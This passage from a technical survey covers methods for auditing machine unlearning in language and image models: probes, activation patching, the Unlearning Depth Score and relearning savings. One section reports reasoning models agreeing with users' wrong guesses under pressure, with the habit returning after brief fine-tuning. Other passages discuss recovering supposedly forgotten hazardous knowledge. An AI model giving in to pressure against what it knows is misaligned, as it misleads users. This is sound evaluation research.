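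The probe succeeds only if the model represents a deleted rule in the same way as the kept rules for that symbol. The deleted rule can hardly be inferred from the kept ones, because the grammar's rules are random. Knowing three of the pairs that stand for a symbol gives almost no information about the other three.

The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but the probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% for orders of magnitude more training steps before it fell. Luo and colleagues found that the time until the model stopped using the rules scaled with $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, as expected if the updates push steadily in one direction. The time until the probe failed scaled with $1/\eta^2$, which fits a slow random drift of the weights. The probe's eventual failure also shows that its success depends on what is in the model.

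While the probe still worked, the fine-tuned model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a network starting from random weights learned them. After the probe had failed, most of that advantage was gone.

A transfer probe is less reliable for real facts, because correlations in the retained data carry over to the forgotten data. Suppose the auditor trains the birthplace probe on people the model was meant to remember and tests it on the forgotten ones. Names also predict birthplaces among the remembered people, so the probe learns that link and still scores 70%. The transfer design excludes only the links found in the forget set's labels alone, such as that everyone who attended a certain invented school comes from the same town.

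For a multiple-choice benchmark, the auditor could fit the probe on questions about history or law and test it on hazardous biology. The probe then gets no biology from its labels and can learn only how the model represents the option it favours. If the model favours an option because ordinary biology rules out the others, the probe will still identify that option, so the comparison with a model trained on filtered data is still necessary. A low score is as ambiguous here as it is for a probe trained on TOFU's retained authors.

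### Scoring only what the activations add

When an auditor can write down the related knowledge, the probe can have it for free. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this for studies of grammar. Let $B$ be a baseline representation, $\phi(X)$ the activations, and square brackets the joining of two lists of numbers. They train one probe on the baseline and the activations together, and another of the same size in which zeros replace the activations. The score is

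$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The usual alternative subtracts the baseline's score from that of a probe on the activations alone, $\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$. The two can disagree even in sign. In the birthplace example, let $B$ state the language of each name, which gives 70%. Suppose the unlearning method left 30% of the birthplaces but scrambled the activations so that they no longer show the language. A probe on the activations alone scores

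$$0.30 + 0.70 \cdot 0.25 = 0.475.$$

Subtracting the baseline gives −22.5 points, which suggests complete forgetting even though the activations still hold some birthplaces. If the probe on both inputs can tell which people's birthplaces remain, it uses those and relies on the language for everyone else. Its accuracy is then $0.30 + 0.70 \cdot 0.70 = 0.79$, and the conditional score is 9 points, which is exactly what the remaining birthplaces add.

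When performance is measured as negative cross-entropy, the conditional score estimates how much information about the answer the probe can use in the activations but not in the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues calculated this score in bits for ELMo, using the model's context-free word representations as $B$. On coarse part-of-speech tags, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20. The word itself already supplies most of the information that the second layer had lost. For grammatical relation labels, conditioning on the baseline reduced the difference between the layers from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

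With only a few hundred questions, a probe that takes four baseline numbers joined to 4,096 activations can fail to make good use of the four, and so do worse on held-out questions than the baseline alone. An auditor who finds a negative conditional score should therefore try stronger regularisation on the activations before concluding that they add nothing.

The larger difficulty is the choice of $B$. Anything the auditor leaves out of $B$, including deductions from retained facts, counts as something the activations add. The most complete choice is the activations of a never-trained model on the same questions. If the auditor has such a model, comparing the two accuracies directly is enough for most purposes. The conditional score is worth the extra work when the unlearning method has also damaged related knowledge, as RMU did with college virology. The unlearned model can then score below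 the never-trained model overall and still hold some of the facts it was meant to forget.

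## Decodable knowledge and knowledge the model can use

If a probe scores far higher on an unlearned model than on a model that has the same related knowledge but was never trained on the forget set, the auditor can say that the unlearned model's activations hold information from the forget set. The model may still be unable to use that information, because the probe isn't part of the model and may read the activations in ways that the model's own layers don't.

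### Three levels of use

Information is *usable* if the model's own computation can draw on it to affect the output. (Xu and colleagues used the word differently, for information that a given family of probes can extract.) It can be usable at three levels:

- **Expressed:** the model's output already draws on the information when someone asks an ordinary question.
- **Elicitable:** the output would draw on it under another prompt, or after a small change inside the model, with no further training.
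- **Relearnable:** the output would draw on it after brief further training, sooner than in a model that never had it.

Models that haven't been through unlearning still have plenty of knowledge that they don't express. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates the facts a model has encoded from those it can recall. It tests encoding by prompting the model to reproduce a fact in its original Wikipedia context, so a model can pass that test and still fail a direct question. The paper acknowledges that a model can also reproduce a fact by inferring it from others. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines *hidden knowledge* as present when some function of a model's internal states ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In three language models, scoring answers using internal states found on average 40% more knowledge than any external method. A gap between what a probe can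 decode and what a model answers is therefore normal, so finding one after unlearning doesn't prove that the unlearning created it.

The standard is strictest for privacy. After a promise to delete someone's records, unlearning falls short if a probe can recover more of that information from the unlearned model than from a model retrained without the records, whether or not the unlearned model can use it. Someone with access to the weights could train a probe on people whose birthplaces they know and use it to recover the birthplaces of others, without the model ever outputting one.

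For dangerous capabilities, whether the model can use knowledge matters more than whether a probe can decode it. An attacker who has to label several hundred answers to fit a probe already has much of the knowledge, and gets only a classifier that picks multiple-choice answers. A model that explains a procedure when someone rephrases the request is far more useful to the attacker. If the developer offers the model only through an interface, the main concern is what prompts can elicit. If the weights are public or customers can fine-tune the model, changes to the model's internals and relearning matter too.

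### What the answer leaves out

The simplest evidence that a model has unused knowledge is a probe that gets the right answer where the model gets it wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why that is weaker evidence than it looks. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the model's final state just before its output layer, $S$ the scores (logits) of the candidate answers, and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest score. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for an ideal decoder that sees $X$. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$, and by the data-processing inequality neither step can add information, so

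$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z}).$$

Comparing a probe with the model's answer compares only the two ends of this chain. Information missing from the answer may have been lost between $R$ and $S$, in which case the output layer drops it. Or it may still be in the scores and be lost only when the highest one is chosen.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two candidates. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $R = Z$, and let the two scores be

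$$S = (0,\; Z - 2).$$

The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always picks candidate 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on $R$ is right every time the model is wrong, but the second score also gives the answer in those cases, since −1 means that the answer is 1. In bits, $H(Z \mid R) = H(Z \mid S) = 0$ and $H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) = 1$. Adding a single constant, 1.5, to the second score would be enough for the model to express this information and answer correctly every time.

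A model with 4,096 activations in its final state and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens computes 32,000 scores from those 4,096 numbers, so the full list of scores normally determines the final state exactly. An auditor normally loses information only by looking at a few candidate tokens or just the top-scoring one.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to find out where the loss occurs in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. Each prompt listed six pairs of an entity and a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity. They fitted one linear decoder to the final state and another to the model's scores for 25 candidate tasks, then compared the two on trials that the model got wrong. At the last checkpoint, which had 193 wrong trials, the decoders did about equally well. The difference in log loss (the average penalty for giving the correct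 answer low probability) was −0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore detected no information in the state that the scores lacked.

The test was weak, though. The state decoder was right on 14.0% of these trials and the score decoder on 18.1%, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six listed tasks. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per task, and comparing decoders that learned so little can't show which input contains more information.

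#### Readable before the model can say it

A related gap appears early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed how Pythia models learn to match verbs to subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The output layer, or *readout*, holds a list of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's score is $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final state. The model's preference therefore depends on

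$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}).$$

The model's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on the component of $h$ along $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, while a linear probe can learn any direction from its labels. If singular and plural subjects differ only along a perpendicular direction, the probe can be right every time while the model scores the correct verb higher only half the time. He and colleagues call information *available* when a linear probe can decode it and *natively expressed* when the model's own readout scores the right token higher.

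In Pythia-6.9B, the probe's accuracy was close to 100% after 512 of 143,000 training steps, when the model's own preferences were still at chance. Readouts taken from other intermediate checkpoints did no better. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, so neither the prompt's wording nor the fitting of the probe explains the result. By the end of training, the model's own readout had caught up with the probe on several tasks. In 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, the gap closed sooner when the readout learned faster.

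Unlearning can stop a model from expressing knowledge that a probe can still decode. In Gao and colleagues' image classifiers, the forgotten class often stayed decodable after the last layer had stopped expressing it.

### Information that plays no part in the answer

Some decodable information plays no role in a model's answers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. The team then fitted a probe to predict the tense of new sentences.

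For one type of recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an ordinary sample of the same size. Guessing would give 50%. The probe couldn't have memorised the main verbs' tenses, because its training and test sentences had no main verbs in common. Much of the tense information came from the word representations, which were pretrained on other text. With the ordinary training data, starting from random word representations cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance. In artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could recover a property from models with accuracy well above chance, even when the property was random noise with respect to the task.

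#### Removing a property to see whether it mattered

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its activations. If the model relies on the property, its predictions should get worse. They removed properties from BERT's activations with the procedure that Kumar and colleagues later tested: fit a linear probe for the property, delete the directions it uses, and repeat until no such probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and compared its accuracy with that on the original activations.

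Removing many directions damages a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they supplied the true value of the removed property and fine-tuned the output layer, to check that the loss of that property explained the damage. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly when they were visible in the input.

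| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
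| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can tell where phrases start and end with over 80% accuracy, yet removing this information from the model doesn't hurt its word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurts prediction far more than removing random directions does. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much removing a property hurt prediction.

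The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues count the relations as important, but removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, so very little of the activations remained. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing relations and removing random directions both left 4.67% accuracy. The test also covers only what linear probes can read at the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and not need them by the end.

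An auditor should run this test on the original model, because if the unlearned model already fails the forgotten questions, its failure after more information is removed is uninformative. If removing the probe's directions from the original model leaves its answers intact, the probe has found a by-product, like the memorisation signal that Rupa and Andy removed from Pythia-70M with little effect on recitation. Finding the same by-product after unlearning gives little evidence about whether the knowledge could come back.

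The geometry of a probe alone can't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. It ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

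#### Reading the wrong thing

A probe can also read information that the model uses for a different purpose than the auditor assumes. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied models that reason in text before answering. They took the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and fitted separate probes for the candidate about to appear and for the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing, and became highly accurate only just before the model wrote that answer.

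The order reversed in another experiment, which used a different model, different questions and a probe that read the whole reasoning so far. Han and colleagues don't know which of these changes caused the reversal. An auditor who probes an unlearned model partway through its reasoning could likewise conclude that the model still favours an answer it is about to mention and reject.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

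Amnesic probing deletes information and checks whether the model performs worse. *Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with those from another, then runs the remaining layers on them. Lee and colleagues built the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) on this idea. It requires three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a retain model, TOFU's retain90, which was not trained on the 20 authors to be forgotten.

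The score concerns only the part of an answer that states the fact. In TOFU's answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre, that part is "Historical Fiction". For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give the original model the question and the true answer, and record the log-probability of each token of the fact, given everything before it.
2. Give the retain model the same text and store its activations at the positions where it predicts those tokens.
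3. Run the original model again, but at one layer overwrite its activations at those positions with the retain model's. The later layers continue from there.
4. Record how far the average log-probability of the fact's tokens has dropped, and repeat for every layer.
5. Keep the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05. At these layers, the original model carried something about the fact that the retain model lacks.
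6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the unlearned model's activations.

Let $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ and $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ be the drops at layer $\ell$ from the retain and unlearned models' activations. The share of the knowledge erased at that layer is

$$r_\ell = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

where clipping sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The score for the question weights each layer that passed step 5 by how much knowledge it carried:

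$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}}.$$

Averaging over questions gives the model's score. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as those of a model that never saw the author, and 0 means that they work as well as the original model's. Because $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ cancels in the numerator, the score is the total drop that the unlearned model causes, after clipping, divided by the total drop that the retain model causes.

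The table shows five of the layers for one such question, where the fact is "historical fiction". The unlearning method, IdkDPO, trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. The last column uses the *logit lens*, which feeds a middle layer's activations directly into the original model's output layer.

| Layer | Drop from retain model | Drop from unlearned model | Share erased | Share erased, by logit lens |
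|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, patching in the retain model's activations cuts the probability of each token to about 27% of its former value. Patching in the unlearned model's activations cuts it only to about 74%, so they still contain most of what the original model needs. Over all the layers included in the score, the patching score for this question is 0.209. The logit lens score is 0.801, which would suggest that the method had erased most of the fact.

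Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how unlearning distorts activations. A fixed output layer can't decode a rotated or shifted activation, but the original model's remaining layers can convert it back into a decodable form. Layer 15 is the last layer, so no layers remain to do this, and the two methods give matching results there.

#### Checks on models with known exposure

TOFU makes it possible to test the score on models whose exposure is known. With retain90 as the reference, Lee and colleagues scored models that had skipped different shares of the 20 authors. For the version of Llama with one billion parameters, the scores were:

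| Share of the forgotten authors never seen | UDS |
|---|---|
| 0% (the original model) | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.153 |
| 50% | 0.496 |
| 100% (retain90) | 1.000 |

The first and last rows provide little evidence, because patching a model with its own activations changes nothing and retain90 is compared with itself. In the more informative middle rows, half of the exposure gives a score of about one half, with similar figures at three and eight billion parameters (0.482 and 0.455).

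The UDS was then compared with 19 other metrics. *Faithfulness* is the probability that a metric correctly ranks two randomly chosen models, one trained on the forgotten authors and one trained without them. The UDS reached 0.971. The best output-only metric, the truth ratio, reached 0.947, and the logit lens reached 0.927. Centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same examples in their activations, reached 0.648. Unlearning can rearrange activations without removing any knowledge, and two models can also arrange them differently for reasons unrelated to the forget set.

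The 60 models behind these faithfulness figures had not been unlearned. The comparison shows that the UDS detects knowledge in models that learned it in the ordinary way, and output metrics are nearly as good at that. The evidence for looking inside the model comes from 150 unlearned models, where Lee and colleagues tested how stable each metric was when they compressed the weights or retrained the model on the forget set for one pass. The UDS was the most stable overall, at 0.932 out of 1, against 0.879 for the logit lens and 0.379 for the truth ratio. None of the 20 metrics was a trained probe, so these figures don't show whether the UDS is better than one.

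Without a retain model, an auditor can skip the first round of patching and average the drops from the unlearned model alone. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994), but it provides no zero point for measuring how much knowledge is left.

#### The original model does the reading

The UDS patches the unlearned model's activations into the original model and runs the original later layers on them. A score near 0 therefore shows that the activations still contain the information the *original* later layers need, but not that the unlearned model's own later layers could use it. In the extreme case, Jeon and colleagues' head distillation, the encoder is unchanged, so its patching score would be 0 even though the network never predicts the forgotten class.

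The original model acts as a powerful probe that the auditor didn't have to train. It avoids one of the worst problems with ordinary probes, because it can't learn answers from labels. But it still contains the forgotten facts, and the patch covers only the positions where it predicts the answer. When the patch is at an early layer, the later layers can probably look the fact up again from the author's name, whose activations are still the original's. This may be why patching layers 0 to 4 had almost no effect in the example above, and why the score needs its first round to find the layers that matter.

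The clipping also hides damage, because a method that scrambles the activations far beyond the retain model's level gets the same score of 1 as a method that matches that level.

### Changes that bring the answer with them

An experiment shows that an unlearned model can use its leftover information only if the model's own layers decode it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests this in image classifiers by patching. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features specific to the forgotten class, restores their original values inside the unlearned network, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the network predicts the forgotten class again, the paper counts the class as suppressed rather than deleted.

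However, the restored values come from the original model. If the network names the class, its later layers can still use those features, but it may no longer compute them from a picture by itself. This test complements the UDS, which measures whether the information survives in the activations rather than whether later layers can use it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering experiment shows how easily an intervention can supply the answer. When their probe disagreed with Pythia-1.4B's output, they pushed the activations from the model's answer towards the probe's answer. At the last checkpoint, this corrected 174 of the 271 wrong answers, while a random push of the same size corrected 21 and a push towards the true answer corrected 241. At an earlier checkpoint, pushing towards the true answer already corrected 239 of 298 wrong answers, while pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only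 56. The later layers would output more or less whatever answer the researchers pushed the activations towards, so a corrected answer isn't evidence that the model would have found it alone.

Recovering forgotten answers is better evidence that the model kept them when the change made to the model can hold little information itself. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) added one fixed direction per layer to an unlearned model and recovered a substantial part of the forgotten answers, even when the researchers had derived the direction from questions about retained content. A direction that is the same for every question can hardly contain hundreds of separate facts. The researchers chose the strength that recovered the most, so their figure is a worst case for unlearning. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies small networks, restoring a single saved number partly exposed an output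 that training had suppressed. The same change didn't work in some of the paper's other networks, and the paper doesn't claim that language models behave the same way.

The control is to make the same change to a model that was never trained on the forgotten data. If that model also starts to give the right answers, they came from the change. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) uses this comparison in its measure for image classifiers. It adds small amounts of noise to the forgotten pictures and compares how the unlearned and retrained networks respond. The measure is 1 for the retrained network and above 1 for the original. Some unlearning methods score below 1, which indicates that they removed information the retrained network still has.

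### Relearning faster than a never-trained model

Relearning tests the weakest level of use, again by comparison with a never-trained model. One simple measure is

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{never-trained}}},$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a fixed accuracy on the same data with the same settings. Psychologists have used the idea since Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

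Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, measured savings in speech recognition. They wanted to explain why people adopted abroad as children relearn the sounds of their birth language faster, even though they remember none of it. They trained models to transcribe one language, such as German, for up to 8,400 steps, then switched abruptly to another, such as French. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%. The decoder got 25.4% from shuffled audio, so the model was no longer using the German speech. By the end, the models transcribed French as well as models trained only on French.

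When Plantinga and colleagues retrained the models on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models (95% interval 12.3 to 16.2). Some of this difference could have come from having learned any second language, so the team also trained models that had started with English. The German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer steps than the English-first models (10.9 to 14.8).

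The English-first models were also needed to interpret the probe. A linear probe for German speech sounds did better on the early layers of the German-first models than on those of French-only models, but it also did better on the English-first models. English and German are related, so part of what the probe detected was not specific to German. Relearning speed separated the two groups, but a measure that compares how two models arrange the same recordings could not clearly do so.

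Plantinga and colleagues then exchanged groups of layers between German-first and French-only models. The relearning advantage shrank most when they exchanged the earliest layers, where the probe had found the clearest traces. This is unusually good evidence that a decodable trace affects relearning.

The comparison model should also have had as much training on the questions as the unlearned model. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) trained models to pair an entity and a relation with an answer, let the pairing fade during later training, and then measured relearning. The models relearned these pairings faster than they learned matched new ones, with a mean advantage of 0.177 nats (a unit of log-probability). This might only reflect earlier training on the same questions, so the researchers also trained the models on some questions with a different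 answer. Those questions showed no advantage when the models later learned the right answer (−0.002 nats). An auditor can use the same control by taking a model that was never trained on the forgotten material and first training it on false answers to the forgotten questions.

Results without a never-trained comparison are harder to interpret. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that a pretrained robot-control model regained its peak on forgotten tasks in under 10% of the original training steps, while a model without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as it had the first time. The paper concludes that the pretrained model had kept the knowledge. That may well be true, but the model had also learned other tasks in the meantime, which could have made any similar task quicker to learn. Testing a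 pretrained model that had learned the other tasks but never this one would show how much they contributed to the speedup.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares the relearning curves of models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic with those of fully retrained models. Models treated with the usual methods, including RMU, relearned quickly. A randomly initialized network trained to copy an unlearned model's outputs behaved the same but relearned much more slowly. Much of what made relearning fast was therefore in the unlearned model's weights and wasn't transferred by training on its outputs.

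Relearning speed also depends on more than knowledge, as the transformed versions of O'Brien and colleagues' models showed. Savings are more convincing evidence of retained knowledge when they appear on facts outside the relearning data, as in Deeb and Roger's split. Relearning in 14% fewer steps breaks a promise to delete data, because it reveals that the model once had the data, but it is little help to someone who wants to restore a dangerous capability.

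### When a high probe score supports a claim about use

A probe alone can't establish that a model can use the knowledge the probe reads, but probe scores can help an auditor decide which models to examine first. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that the success rate of attacks on unlearned models was more strongly related to a measure of knowledge left in the activations than to a standard test for whether text was in the training data. This relationship is a pattern across models of up to seven billion parameters, so it can't establish whether any one of them can use that knowledge.

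To go from a high probe score to the claim that the model can still use the knowledge, an auditor needs evidence for each of these conditions:

1. **The information comes from the forget set.** The same probe should score clearly lower on a never-trained model that has the related knowledge.
2. **The original model relied on what the probe reads.** Removing the probe's directions from the original model should damage its answers to the forgotten questions more than removing equally many random directions.
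3. **The unlearned model's own layers can still act on it.** Another prompt, or an internal change too small to contain the answers, should bring the answers back, and the same prompt or change should not produce them in a never-trained model.

If the third test fails and outsiders can train the model, the auditor can test relearning instead. To pass, the unlearned model should reach a given accuracy on held-out forgotten facts in fewer steps than a never-trained model, and a model first trained on false answers to the same questions should show no such advantage. Passing this test supports only the claim that the knowledge is relearnable.

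The second condition can fail while the third holds, for example if the model stores a fact in a form that the probe missed and the probe picked up something else. The prompts or the internal change, not the probe, are then the only evidence that the model can use the fact. If only the first condition holds, the evidence shows only that a probe can read forget-set information from the activations. That shows that the developer hasn't kept a promise to delete the data, but it doesn't show that the model still has a dangerous capability.

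## Uncertainty, positive controls and a worked audit

To count as evidence, an unlearned model's probe score must exceed a never-trained model's by a margin that depends on the number of questions, how much never-trained models differ from one another, and how the auditor picked the layer. The comparison is worth making only if the probe first passes its positive control on the original model.

### One probe that passed its positive control and one that failed

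*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* studies two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both often answer trivia questions correctly when simply asked, but they tend to agree with a user's wrong guess if the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells them to keep the user happy. The researchers wanted to remove this habit without removing the knowledge. One of their methods, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. It cut the rate of giving in on new questions from 66.6% to 0.7% for QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% for the distilled model.

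The researchers then ran a pressured and a neutral version of each question through the models and stored the activations at the last token of each prompt, at every eighth layer. They trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, so that each prompt was scored by a probe that had not been trained on it. Accuracy was 0.99 for the original models and between 0.93 and 0.99 after unlearning.

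The probe passed its positive control, but it detects whether the prompt tells the model to please the user, and unlearning was never meant to remove that information. Only the pressured prompts contain this instruction, so any model that takes in its prompt should give a probe enough to separate them from the neutral ones, including a model that never gave in to pressure. A high score after unlearning may even be desirable, because the researchers' own method, PACT, trains the model to mention the pressure in its reasoning and still answer truthfully.

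A probe for the habit itself has to predict whether the model is about to give in. The researchers tried this on the original models, labeling each question by whether the model gave in. The area under the curve was at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for the distilled model, where guessing gives 0.5. They therefore didn't use this probe to judge removal, and wrote that one can't tell from these activations whether a precursor of giving in survives.

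That was the right decision. The distilled model had only 120 test questions, and it gave in on roughly 65% of them. The area under the curve for a useless probe would then vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.055, so 0.58 could easily be luck. If the researchers had run the probe after unlearning anyway and got 0.50, they could have announced that the precursor was gone, even though they would have got about the same number if unlearning had done nothing.

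Relearning gives better evidence that the removal was shallow. Ten training steps on ten examples of giving in raised the unlearned QwQ's rate of giving in on held-out questions from 1.1% to 65.2%, measured by automatic answer matching. The same examples made the original QwQ give in on 44% of the questions where it had not given in before. This comparison isn't quite fair, because those were the questions on which the original was least inclined to give in.

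In a knowledge audit, the original model has to score well above the never-trained model, not just above chance, because the probe can only show forgetting within the gap between them. If the original scores 45% and the never-trained model 41%, a score of 41% for the unlearned model is almost uninformative. The auditor can try another prompt, another position or a more powerful probe. If none of them widens the gap, the auditor should report that the probe can't be used to evaluate this unlearning method.

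### Ten retrained models as a reference

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured how much retrained models vary when only the random seed changes. They removed one class, apparently airplanes, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and retrained ten models with different seeds. Training all ten took 3,519 seconds, just under an hour, on an A100 GPU.

Yong and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the activations before the last layer, using all the training pictures with their correct labels. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the original model, a retrained model and seven unlearning methods. The last column shows how similar each model's activations on the forgotten class are to those of the retrained models, measured by centered kernel alignment, which has a maximum of 1.

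| Model | Probe, forgotten class | Probe, retained classes | Similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 45.1% | 98.3% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98.1% | 0.52 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4% | 85.2% | 0.44 |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 23.9% | 0.02 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 96.5% | 0.63 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 97.5% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98.1% | 0.63 |

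Probe accuracy on the retrained model is again far above the 10% chance level. Models unlearned with SSD, Amnesiac and the two POUR methods almost never predicted the forgotten class, yet probe accuracy on that class was 25 to 38 points higher than for the retrained model. UNSIR's probe accuracy is closer to the retrained model's, but UNSIR badly damaged the network, leaving it with only 23.9% accuracy on the retained classes.

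The 45.1% seems to come from a single network. Its output accuracies match, to two decimal places, those of an extra retrained model that Yong and colleagues kept out of their reference group. They had ten more retrained networks and could have reported the probe's spread across them with little extra effort.

They did use the ten models to calibrate six other measures, including the similarity of activations on forgotten pictures, the similarity of activations on retained pictures, and whether unlearning moved the average activation in the same direction as retraining does.

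1. Compute the measure for pairs of retrained models and build a reference interval from the results.
2. Check whether the audited model's value lies outside the interval.
3. Draw ten models from the reference group at random, with repeats allowed, and rebuild the interval. Do this 10,000 times. This resampling is called a *bootstrap*.
4. Count how often the audited model lies outside. A rate of at least 95% gives the verdict "detected", a rate of at most 5% gives "no signature", and anything between is "inconclusive".

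For similarity on the forgotten class, the interval ran from 0.777 to 0.836. Two retrained models therefore differ noticeably from each other, and even retraining doesn't achieve the similarity of 1 that a developer might aim for. All seven methods got the verdict "detected" on all six measures, except that POUR-P was inconclusive on two measures for retained pictures.

Yong and colleagues ran the extra retrained model through the same procedure and call it a positive control. Unlike the positive control described above, it checks that the procedure doesn't raise a false alarm about a model that never saw the class. The model was rated "no signature" on five measures and "inconclusive" on the sixth, where it fell outside the interval in 18% of the resamples.

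#### Why lying inside the interval isn't a pass

Yong and colleagues conclude that a model outside the interval differs from retrained models on that measure. They don't certify that a model inside it forgot, because the auditor has only failed to find a difference.

Each measure covers only one property at one layer. SCRUB's probe accuracy was within a point of the retrained model's, so an auditor who ran only the probe would have passed it. But its activations resembled those of the retrained models even less than the original model's did (0.52 against 0.58). The interval also widens if the reference models are few or scattered, so a careless choice of references makes the test easier to pass.

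A score outside the interval doesn't prove that knowledge remains, either. Amnesiac's similarity of 0.09 could mean that the method rearranged the activations without keeping much about airplanes, and UNSIR's 0.02 mostly reflects damage.

Yong and colleagues therefore also tested relearning. They fine-tuned models on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes over the training data) until accuracy on the class's test pictures reached 90%.

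| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

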